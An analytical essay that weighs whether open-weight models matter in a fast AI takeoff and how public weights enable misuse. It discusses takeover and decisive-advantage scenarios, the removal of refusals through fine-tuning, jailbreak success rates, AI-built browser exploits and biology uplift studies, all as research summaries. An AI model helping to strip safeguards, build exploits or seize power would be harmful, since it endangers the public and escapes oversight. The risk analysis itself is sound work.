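Dickson had estimated that open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones. Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion "it is so long that it means irrelevance". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs do research that produces better AIs, which then do the next round of research faster. If he is right, a scenario can leave out open models even if companies keep publishing them.

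Dickson answered that this was not obvious to many AI researchers, himself included. He asked for the mechanism and for a survey or a formal argument. Kokotajlo said the claim followed from the speed of the takeoff in *AI 2027* and cited the scenario's research page. He had no survey and would not have trusted one, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question.

The takeoff forecast on that page, from the AI Futures Project, begins with an AI that codes better than any human. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next milestone, shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up research by then, and repeats the calculation for each milestone up to general superintelligence, which arrives about a year after the start. The result is an estimate of the leader's speed. Dickson was asking how that speed affects everyone else, and simple arithmetic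 answers most of his question.

### What four months are worth

A leader keeps working while a follower catches up with its old position. The follower is therefore always missing

lag × the leader's average speed during the lag

Speed is 1 when human researchers work without AI, so the result is in months of ordinary progress. The AI R&D progress multiplier, m, speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, so the leader's overall speed is (m + 1) ÷ 2. The table applies this formula to a lag of four months, the low end of the 2026 estimates for open weights. The lag behind a laboratory's unreleased models is longer.

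| Multiplier | Where it occurs in *AI 2027* | Algorithmic progress in four months | Overall progress in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | OpenBrain, early 2026 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 | OpenBrain, January 2027 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 4 | OpenBrain, March 2027 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 10 | DeepCent, August 2027 | 40 months | 22 months |
| 25 | OpenBrain, August 2027 | 100 months | 52 months |
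| 50 | OpenBrain, September 2027 | 200 months | 102 months |

The gaps in the last rows are too large because OpenBrain does not run at those speeds for four months. Its multiplier is 2 in late 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each figure holds until the next one, a follower four months behind at the end of September is missing 4 + 4 + 25 + 50 = 83 months of algorithmic progress, rather than 200. That is a little too low, since the multiplier must have climbed between March and August. With computing power included, the gap is about three and a half years of ordinary progress. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 about three years before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview.

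By the same calculation, a follower a year behind is missing 107 months of algorithmic progress, and a follower two months behind is missing 75. Most of the loss comes from August and September. In a takeoff this fast, it makes little difference whether open models are two months behind or twelve. Kokotajlo could have made his claim stronger, because the lag of four to six months that researchers measured in 2026 would have left open models hardly better off than the one-year lag that Dickson assumed.

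### Distance and clock time

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull far ahead even if AI progress was gradual and involved many projects. In a January 2021 correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that only the leader has, and the other is the time the others need to reach the leader's present position.

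He illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

Dickson was thinking about how many months followers lag behind the leading developers, which matters for misuse. Kokotajlo was thinking about the gap in capability, which matters in a race between developers. When AI speeds up AI research, that gap can grow enormously while the lag in months stays the same.

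The correction also describes an effect that helps followers. Suppose the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. In the analogy, a strong wind now pushes both cars, so the first car's lead grows slightly in distance but becomes much shorter in time. If a follower is 12 months behind and shared discoveries make everyone ten times faster, it covers the original distance between them in little more than a month.

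Published weights mostly help the followers. A model several months behind the leader's own can't do much for the leader's research, although the leader can use any new methods published with it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs make its important discoveries and OpenBrain keeps them secret, so public research contributes little to its progress. Kokotajlo's claim about open models depends on this. If most progress came from public research, his own correction would count against the claim.

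### When followers speed up too

*AI 2027* gives enough figures for DeepCent to examine how a follower's lag changes when both sides use AI for research. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and AI multiplies its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. By November, in the ending where the race continues, DeepCent is three months behind.

In August DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, and in November it is where OpenBrain was in August. It takes three months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two, so it moves about two-thirds as fast. DeepCent's multiplier is at least 10, so those three months contain at least 30 months of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier was no more than 25 when it made the same progress, so the gap in August is at most 50 months. By November DeepCent is missing everything OpenBrain did in August, September and October,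 or roughly 25 + 50 + 50 = 125 months. The lag has grown from two months to three, while the gap in algorithmic progress has grown to roughly two and a half to four times its August size.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes in a model that a laboratory has to quadruple its research chips to double its speed. On that assumption, a follower with half the leader's chips moves at 71 percent of the leader's speed, close to the two-thirds that the scenario's dates imply.

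Gan's follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a rate a, and it learns from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap between them every month. When the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at

gap = (v − a) ÷ δ

Dividing the gap by the leader's speed gives a lag of (1 − a ÷ v) ÷ δ months. Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent a month, so the lag can't exceed about nine and a half months at any steady speed. The gap has no such limit and grows as the leader speeds up. Gan chose these illustrative numbers to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that stops.

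The follower takes a year to close a six-month lag because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the time to catch up is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stopped. If a six-month lag takes twelve months to close, the follower was getting about 80 percent of its progress from the leader when the leader stopped. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

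Open releases could raise δ, since a fast follower that publishes its model passes on what it has learned to all the slower ones. Secrecy would lower it. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would increase only slightly, because people would still work in ordinary institutions. If OpenBrain's security improvements halved δ, the maximum lag in Gan's model would double to about 19 months.

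### Weights without chips

If a university group downloads a model that gives it a multiplier of 4, its research goes four times as fast as before, which may still be very slow.

Chips matter so much because AI researchers need them to run experiments. In March 2027 OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster than normal. This labour makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because programming is just one part of the work. In September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people, but experiments still limit OpenBrain's progress.

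Suppose a group with 1 percent of OpenBrain's chips got Agent-3's weights. If it spent the same 6 percent of its chips on running copies, it would have 2,000 of them, the equivalent of 500 superb programmers at 30 times normal speed. The weights would give it plenty of labour, which is no longer the scarce input, but it would have only a hundredth of OpenBrain's chips for experiments. On Gan's assumption, it would move at a tenth of OpenBrain's speed and fall another 27 days behind every month.

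A large company is better able to keep up with the leader. In a long response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen asks why DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of the story. He quotes Scott Alexander's explanation that "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities", and objects that this should apply to DeepCent too. Gatlen expects the other American companies to keep up by using OpenBrain's released models, reading its papers and hiring its staff.

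DeepCent stole Agent-2 and combined the resources of China's AI companies, which gives it advantages that the trailing American companies lack. Those companies could combine their own resources by publishing weights and methods for one another. The five that the President shuts down in one ending have about 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20. With one and a half times OpenBrain's computing power, they would move about 22 percent faster than OpenBrain had at the same level, if Gan's assumption holds. They would still take more than two years to close a six-month lag, and the takeoff would be over long before that. This favours Kokotajlo's view, though the calculation leaves out everything the coalition could learn from OpenBrain.

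In 2019 Kokotajlo gave a different reason for doubting coalitions. He thought AI research depended on a few brilliant people talking face to face, which coalition members can't share as easily as trade. That argument gets weaker once AIs do the research, because a company can share those AIs by publishing their weights.

For companies outside the leading laboratories, a downloaded model also has an advantage over a rented one. Anthropic restricts customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic uses its best model for this research while hindering others who try. Howard suggested that, to slow AI's self-improvement, the leading laboratory should stop using its best model this way and let everyone else have it. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but was arguing that Anthropic's policy widens the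 gap. Nobody can impose such restrictions on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it may help a small laboratory's research more than a stronger model on someone else's servers.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in 2014, defining it as a level of advantage sufficient to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). This requires much more than making a rival's product obsolete.

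Kokotajlo's 2019 essay tried to estimate how long a lead would give one project a decisive advantage. He argued that on several occasions since the Industrial Revolution, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He reasoned that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be enough. The shorter figure is less than four months, about the lag of open weights in 2026. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more, even in a gradual takeoff.

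His 2021 correction did not change this part. He gave up the assumption that a leader could easily keep a lead of that length while everyone accelerated. He still thought a single company could probably do it if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could improve rapidly through better software, without new chips, because existing hardware could run far more automated researchers than there are human ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a newer model to estimate the probability of different amounts of progress in a short time, starting from when AI can automate AI research.

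| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance of its happening within a year | Chance of its happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The time limits match the two lags in this dispute. If a follower learns nothing from the leader during such a burst, one that starts four months behind has a 40 percent chance of falling at least three years behind, and one that starts a year behind has a 20 percent chance of falling at least ten years behind. Large gaps are therefore quite likely, but the extreme ones that would best justify the word "irrelevance" are not the most likely outcome.

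The model holds computing power constant, which makes it conservative, and its authors warn against trusting the exact numbers. They think progress averaged over a year could be more than 10 times as fast as now, but not 30 times without a major new paradigm. By the formula above, OpenBrain's overall speed in September 2027 is about 25 times normal, which is close to that 30-times limit.

Spillovers between rivals complicate these estimates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates competing developers, each with its own feedback loop, whose advances partly spread to the others. Their capabilities diverge gradually as differences in internal feedback accumulate over successive generations of models. The interval between the first AGI and the first superintelligence is 6.13 units of the model's time when closed laboratories compete, and 4.45 under global competition,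 which includes spillovers between blocs and more research effort. Too many things change between the two settings to attribute the difference to spillovers, but the result suggests that the speed of the leader's takeoff may depend on what its followers do.

Even a large lead is only a lead in software. To dominate its rivals, the leader has to turn it into military or political power before they reach the same level, so the lag in clock time is what matters at this stage. Kokotajlo and colleagues have Agent-5 running by the end of 2027, but American and Chinese factories need until the end of 2028 to build a million robots a month, and left to itself the robot economy would take about a year to double. A rival three months behind would have its own superintelligence for most of that time.

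That is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. DeepCent's AI is much weaker than OpenBrain's, but it controls a nuclear-armed state's research programme and can threaten a war. In both endings the stronger AI makes a deal with it, and in the slowdown ending DeepCent's AI gets a share of the resources in space. So in *AI 2027* a rival can still matter when it is ten years of algorithmic progress behind. DeepCent matters because it has chips, factories and an army, which a hobbyist or small company with the same model would not have.

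Cyberattacks might turn an AI lead into a military advantage faster than robots would. In the scenario, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

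Others doubt that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear weapons. In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, two experts point out that an attacker cannot rehearse a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target, and so can never be nearly certain that it will work. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. The networks connecting leaders to their weapons are more vulnerable, but even a 95 percent effective first strike would still be an enormous gamble. If they are right, a lead in AI research would have to be far larger to be decisive against Russia or China than against a country without nuclear weapons.

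The critic of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, wasn't sure that the takeoff would be fast enough for an eight-month lead to make the leader dominant in every area. The critic also noted that China already makes more batteries, electricity and industrial robots than the United States.

Open weights would change this contest mainly by reaching countries and companies that already have many chips. A government with large data centres but no frontier laboratory could use a released model to start its own research programme a few months behind the frontier. If several governments did this, a leader would have to overcome all of them within those few months. A thousand small groups with the same model would probably not affect who wins, even if some of them caused harm.

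### The premises behind irrelevance

Kokotajlo's claim holds only if the leader's multiplier rises well above its present level before the followers arrive, the leader makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret, and the followers lack the chips to make full use of what they download. The speeds in *AI 2027* are Kokotajlo's best guess, which raises the question of how slow a takeoff could be before the claim failed.

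A one-year lag equals three years of ordinary progress if the leader's multiplier averages 5 during that year, while a four-month lag requires an average of 17. The claim about a one-year lag is fairly robust, since OpenBrain's multiplier is already 4 in March 2027, but extending it to the shorter lags of 2026 requires much more acceleration.

**Bottlenecks** could prevent that. If AI speeds up most of a process but some part stays slow, the slow part limits the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When a fixed share of research time can't be shortened, the multiplier can't exceed 1 divided by that share. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments to run, the maximum is 5. To reach 17, that share would have to fall below 6 percent. *AI 2027* gets past this limit by making the AIs better than the best human researchers at choosing experiments, so that they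 need fewer. It estimates that any multiplier above about 25 requires this.

*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that several kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that as a lab applies more agents and computing power to a problem, a larger share of the effort goes into repeated work. If so, a four-month lag would still mean roughly what it means now, and open models would remain as relevant as they are.

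**A slow takeoff** makes a lag of a given number of months matter less. *AI 2027* treats a takeoff five times slower than the one it describes as plausible. At that pace, a follower four months behind would be in the position of one 24 days behind in the original scenario, and a follower a year behind would be in the position of one a little over two months behind. DeepCent is about that far behind in August 2027, when the American government is worried enough to consider attacking its data centres. So in a slow takeoff, an open-weight model a year behind would be as close to the frontier as the leading rival in the original scenario, and it would matter a great deal to anyone with enough chips to use it.

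The effect of a lag depends on how unevenly progress is spread over the takeoff, as well as on the takeoff's length. In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in 15 months and the second half in three. When it finishes, a follower four months behind is still less than halfway. That follower could look like a close competitor for more than a year and then fall far behind in a few weeks.

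A faster leader runs out of possible improvements sooner. At a multiplier of 50, it would use up five to ten years' worth in five to ten weeks. It would then plateau unless it got more chips or found a new paradigm. During a plateau, followers would eventually catch up by finding the same improvements.

In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain is approaching such a limit with Agent-4, but it soon has Agent-5, which may be a new paradigm. Without a new paradigm, the gap between leader and follower would stay at its widest for only about as long as the lag, so the leader would have to act within that time or lose most of its advantage.

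### How fast AI was speeding up research in 2026

The best public evidence on these speeds comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing to be far ahead but also reports results that count against it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

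In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, citing METR research in which software developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

Some of Anthropic's tests measure the model directly. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97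 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

AI models' judgment about what to try next has improved more slowly. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done at 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The takeoff in *AI 2027* depends heavily on AIs acquiring this kind of judgment.

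These figures are not AI R&D progress multipliers. An engineer who writes four times as much code doesn't discover four times as many algorithms, and the scenario's 50,000 superhuman programmers raise OpenBrain's multiplier only to 4. Anthropic also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is the kind of bottleneck Amdahl's law predicts. The clearest sign it gives of overall acceleration is that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. That is a 75 percent increase in speed, but some of it may come from larger training runs.

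FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) forecast that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic thinks progress could stall but probably won't, and had seen no sign of a stall in its measurements.

The real multiplier in mid-2026 was probably closer to 2 than 4, given the gap between writing code and making discoveries. At 2, a one-year lag equals 18 months of ordinary progress and a four-month lag equals six. At 4, the same lags equal 30 months and ten months. A model ten months behind can still do much of what the leading model can, so on this evidence open models were still relevant in 2026. If the multiplier reaches 17 and the lag is still four months, open models will be as far behind the leader as GPT-4 was behind Mythos Preview.

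## Misuse by terrorists and criminals once near-frontier weights are public

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini in July 2027, a week before putting it on sale. One of them fine-tunes the model on publicly available data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at writing instructions for amateurs. OpenBrain had removed such data from the training material, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to collect it from the internet and train it back in. The American government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

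OpenBrain sells the model anyway. Agent-3-mini is extremely hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training), so terrorists can get little use out of it while it stays on OpenBrain's servers. This protection lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a model that is just as good, and the story includes no date for that.

### When the public would get an equivalent

The lags that researchers measured in 2026 allow a rough estimate, if companies keep publishing their models. The table adds them to July 2027.

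| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Open equivalent of Agent-3-mini | Has OpenBrain built superintelligence by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, average for early 2026 | November 2027 | No |
| 6 to 7 months | Barry, hacking only | January to February 2028 | Only in the race ending |
| 8 to 10 months | Ihle, private benchmarks | March to May 2028 | Yes in the race ending; from April in the slowdown ending |
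| 12 months | Dickson's assumption | July 2028 | Yes |

With the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured, the open model comes out before superintelligence in both endings. It would clearly be too late to matter only if the lag were close to a year.

None of these lags is specific to biology, but the little evidence on biology suggests a short lag. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky requests in either field. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

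In the story, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026. The model could give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons, but OpenBrain reassures the government that it will refuse such requests. An open model four to six months behind would reach Agent-1's level in the second half of 2026, well before July 2027, and anyone who downloaded it could remove its refusals.

### Dickson's three points

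Dickson argued that the risks of open models are harder to mitigate, that worse people will have these models, and that the models become more dangerous if the leading laboratories slow down. He developed the first point in February 2026 in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a response to a long essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei never mentions open models.

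To prevent misuse, Amodei relies on training the model to refuse, running classifiers that block dangerous answers, and denying access to bad customers. Dickson points out that none of these defences works once the weights are released.

The evidence supports him on this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 for hacking, and it never refused.

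Restricting access to AI models prevents misuse only to the extent that unrestricted models are less capable. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 one day after the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. GLM-5.2 ranked third overall in a model comparison, behind Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

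Dickson notes that the companies in *AI 2027* may be reckless but generally want to avoid violence. North Korea, Iran and Russia might never train a frontier model, but they have skilled hackers, computing power and armies. They might use a downloaded model aggressively if they feared permanently losing their place in the world. Other owners might deliberately let an AI run unsupervised.

Dickson also asked how the world would get through 2027 without high-profile drone assassinations. Kokotajlo replied that open models make little difference to this risk, because an assassin can fly a drone by hand, and a drone that steers itself would use a tiny image-recognition model. This seems right, and it narrows the concern about open models to weapons that take rare knowledge to make.

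Dickson's third point, about slowdowns, depends on how long the public has dangerous models before what he calls "the superintelligent AI policeman" arrives.

### Kokotajlo's first reply: few groups want such a weapon

Kokotajlo expected no engineered pandemics before 2028. He thought open models would not be good enough to make a virus on their own, and that few groups wanted one.

He also said that to change his mind, someone would have to show him about ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lack only the knowledge a language model could provide, and show that no group in the past decade or two had both the knowledge and the motive. Nobody in the exchange listed such groups. The second condition matters because if capable, willing groups existed and never attacked, something other than a lack of knowledge must have stopped them.

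This is Kokotajlo's best reply, since it doesn't depend on how fast AI develops. But the number of people who pose a threat depends on how capable the models are. As long as building a weapon takes a skilled team, it makes sense to count organisations. Amodei, whom Dickson quotes, worries that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could replace years of training for disturbed individuals. If a model ever does that, forecasters would have to count individuals too.

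If ten groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. For a thousand individuals with a 0.1 percent chance each, that chance is 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a better model could raise the danger even if no new terrorist organisation formed.

The officials in *AI 2027* evidently don't share Kokotajlo's confidence, because their fear of a leak makes sense only if they believe someone would use the weights.

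### His other replies: surveillance and countermeasures

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2028, superintelligent AIs would use American intelligence data to find groups building biological weapons and would limit the damage if a group succeeded.

Dickson tested this with mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's Safer-3 can offer plans for a mirror organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Anyone could have such plans by February 2029 with a one-year lag, or by June 2028 with the four-month lag. Kokotajlo thought mirror life would no longer be so threatening by then, because the superintelligences could keep people safe even "as the biosphere gets wrecked". He wasn't confident in any of this, and people surviving in a ruined biosphere would be a very weak form of success.

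In the fast takeoff of *AI 2027*, surveillance might still come in time to stop an attack. A group that downloaded an open Agent-3-mini in November 2027 would need materials and months in a laboratory. OpenBrain has superintelligence about one month after the download in the race ending and about five months after it in the slowdown ending.

Dickson objects that catching every such group would require worldwide surveillance, backed by military force, within about two years, and the story never mentions such a system. Few AI leaders would argue for one in public, and Amodei has written that some uses of AI for mass surveillance should perhaps count as crimes against humanity. Dickson also doubts that one country could impose such a system on all the others. This objection is weaker against covert spying, which doesn't need anyone's consent. But a model running offline sends nothing over a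 network, so spies would have to find these groups through their purchases, travel and conversations, including in countries that don't cooperate.

Both of these replies fail in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a pace five times slower than the one in *AI 2027* plausible. If every interval after March 2027 is five times longer, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in November 2028 and builds superintelligence in December 2030. An open model four months behind comes out in March 2029, so the public has it for 21 months before superintelligence instead of one month. If ten groups each have a 1 percent annual chance, the risk over that period rises from under 1 percent to about 16 percent.

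During those 21 months, nobody has the surveillance or countermeasures that Kokotajlo describes. Dickson made the same point about February 2026, when models already showed early signs of helping with biological weapons and "the 'army of superintelligences' is nowhere to be found". A deliberate slowdown also leaves a period without these defenses.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

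The current risk of such misuse depends on what today's open models add to what attackers can already do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

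They first gave the model more reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's improved R1 with a browser. It answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which is closer to the practical work.

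Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles, but it hardly improved, and its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which training on hacking did not fix.

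According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and agreed that the model had not reached High. The experiment probably understates what an attacker could do, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also underrated the rival open models in their comparison, because they did not retrain them.

The experiment also tested whether removing biological training data limits a model's ability in biology. OpenAI had cut several sets of this data roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have achieved little. Removing dangerous material more thoroughly may work better, as Bengio and colleagues reported.

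Wallace and colleagues justified the release partly by noting that other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss on most biology tests. They also warned that if every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the last, a series of steps that each look harmless can take open models to a High level. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) similarly compared Beam with twelve other open models on biological weapons and judged its effect on the risk "Limited". By then, the comparison models included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are far stronger than gpt-oss.

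### How much AI helps a novice with biology

The gpt-oss study measured what models can do, but a terrorist's chances also depend on what a person can do with a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity.

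Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, each worked in only one, usually on a single long task. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several closed models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

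Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who used only the internet. That comparison favors the novices, however, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Two of the findings matter particularly for open weights. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so novices may get better results as they learn to use the models well. And 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In 2025, keeping a model on a company's servers therefore protected the public less than it does in *AI 2027*. Fasano and colleagues' failure to break Claude's safeguards suggests that closed models may have improved since.

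An attacker no longer needs a company's server to use models as strong as those in that study. By spring 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had matched o3's score on Epoch's general index, though equal general scores don't guarantee equal skill in biology.

The study has clear limits. Participants knew whether they had AI access, a few found test questions online, and the group without a scientific background was small. Earlier studies were even smaller, with as few as eight to ten people. Anthropic's own trials found that Claude 4 gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

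The most important limit is that everyone worked at a computer. Growing a pathogen also takes equipment, materials and practical skill, which an accurate answer doesn't supply. Researchers have begun to study this directly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Romero-Severson and colleagues on how much AI improves people's skills in a real biological laboratory. Laboratory trials are needed to settle Kokotajlo's question of whether lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, because written tests can show only that knowledge has become easier to get.

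### Turning published fixes into attacks

With hacking, researchers can test the whole attack. When the developer of an open-source program fixes a security flaw, the fix often appears in the public code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take a lot of time and expertise.

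Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public at the release of each of six Firefox versions between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For every version, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

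Anthropic had earlier run a more limited version of this test on closed models. The test used flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days, and the models attacked only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript instead of the whole browser.

Epoch's result shows that the model can do more than read repairs. Firefox has several layers of protection, and the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The model tried approaches and diagnosed crashes until it had a complete attack. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

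The $1,000 leaves out more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on experiments and on building an offline test environment. That would deter a lone amateur, but it is a one-time cost, and one group could build such a setup and share it. The same method failed on Google Chrome, where they also spent about $100,000. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

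### The share of flaws that attackers use

The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded software flaws, a share that barely changed in 2026, Clubic reported in November. By then, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

The constant 1.4 percent share is reassuring about any single flaw, since most never hurt anyone, but the number of exploited flaws still rose from under 700 to about 1,400. The share could also stay flat while attackers became much more capable, if AI were finding large numbers of flaws in software that nobody wants to attack. By mid-November, GLM-5.3 had been available for at most about three months, which is too little time to judge its effect.

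Criminals may benefit in ways the figure wouldn't capture. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that a privately run AI could help with all the tasks involved. Criminals could manage teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread. Any increase would then show up in the number and speed of break-ins, not in the share of flaws exploited.

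Criminals are interested in these models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

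### The defenders' window

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for people who protect computer systems. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses. The window closes when anyone can download an equivalent. So:

usable window = (date of the open equivalent − date defenders get the closed model) − time to find, repair and install

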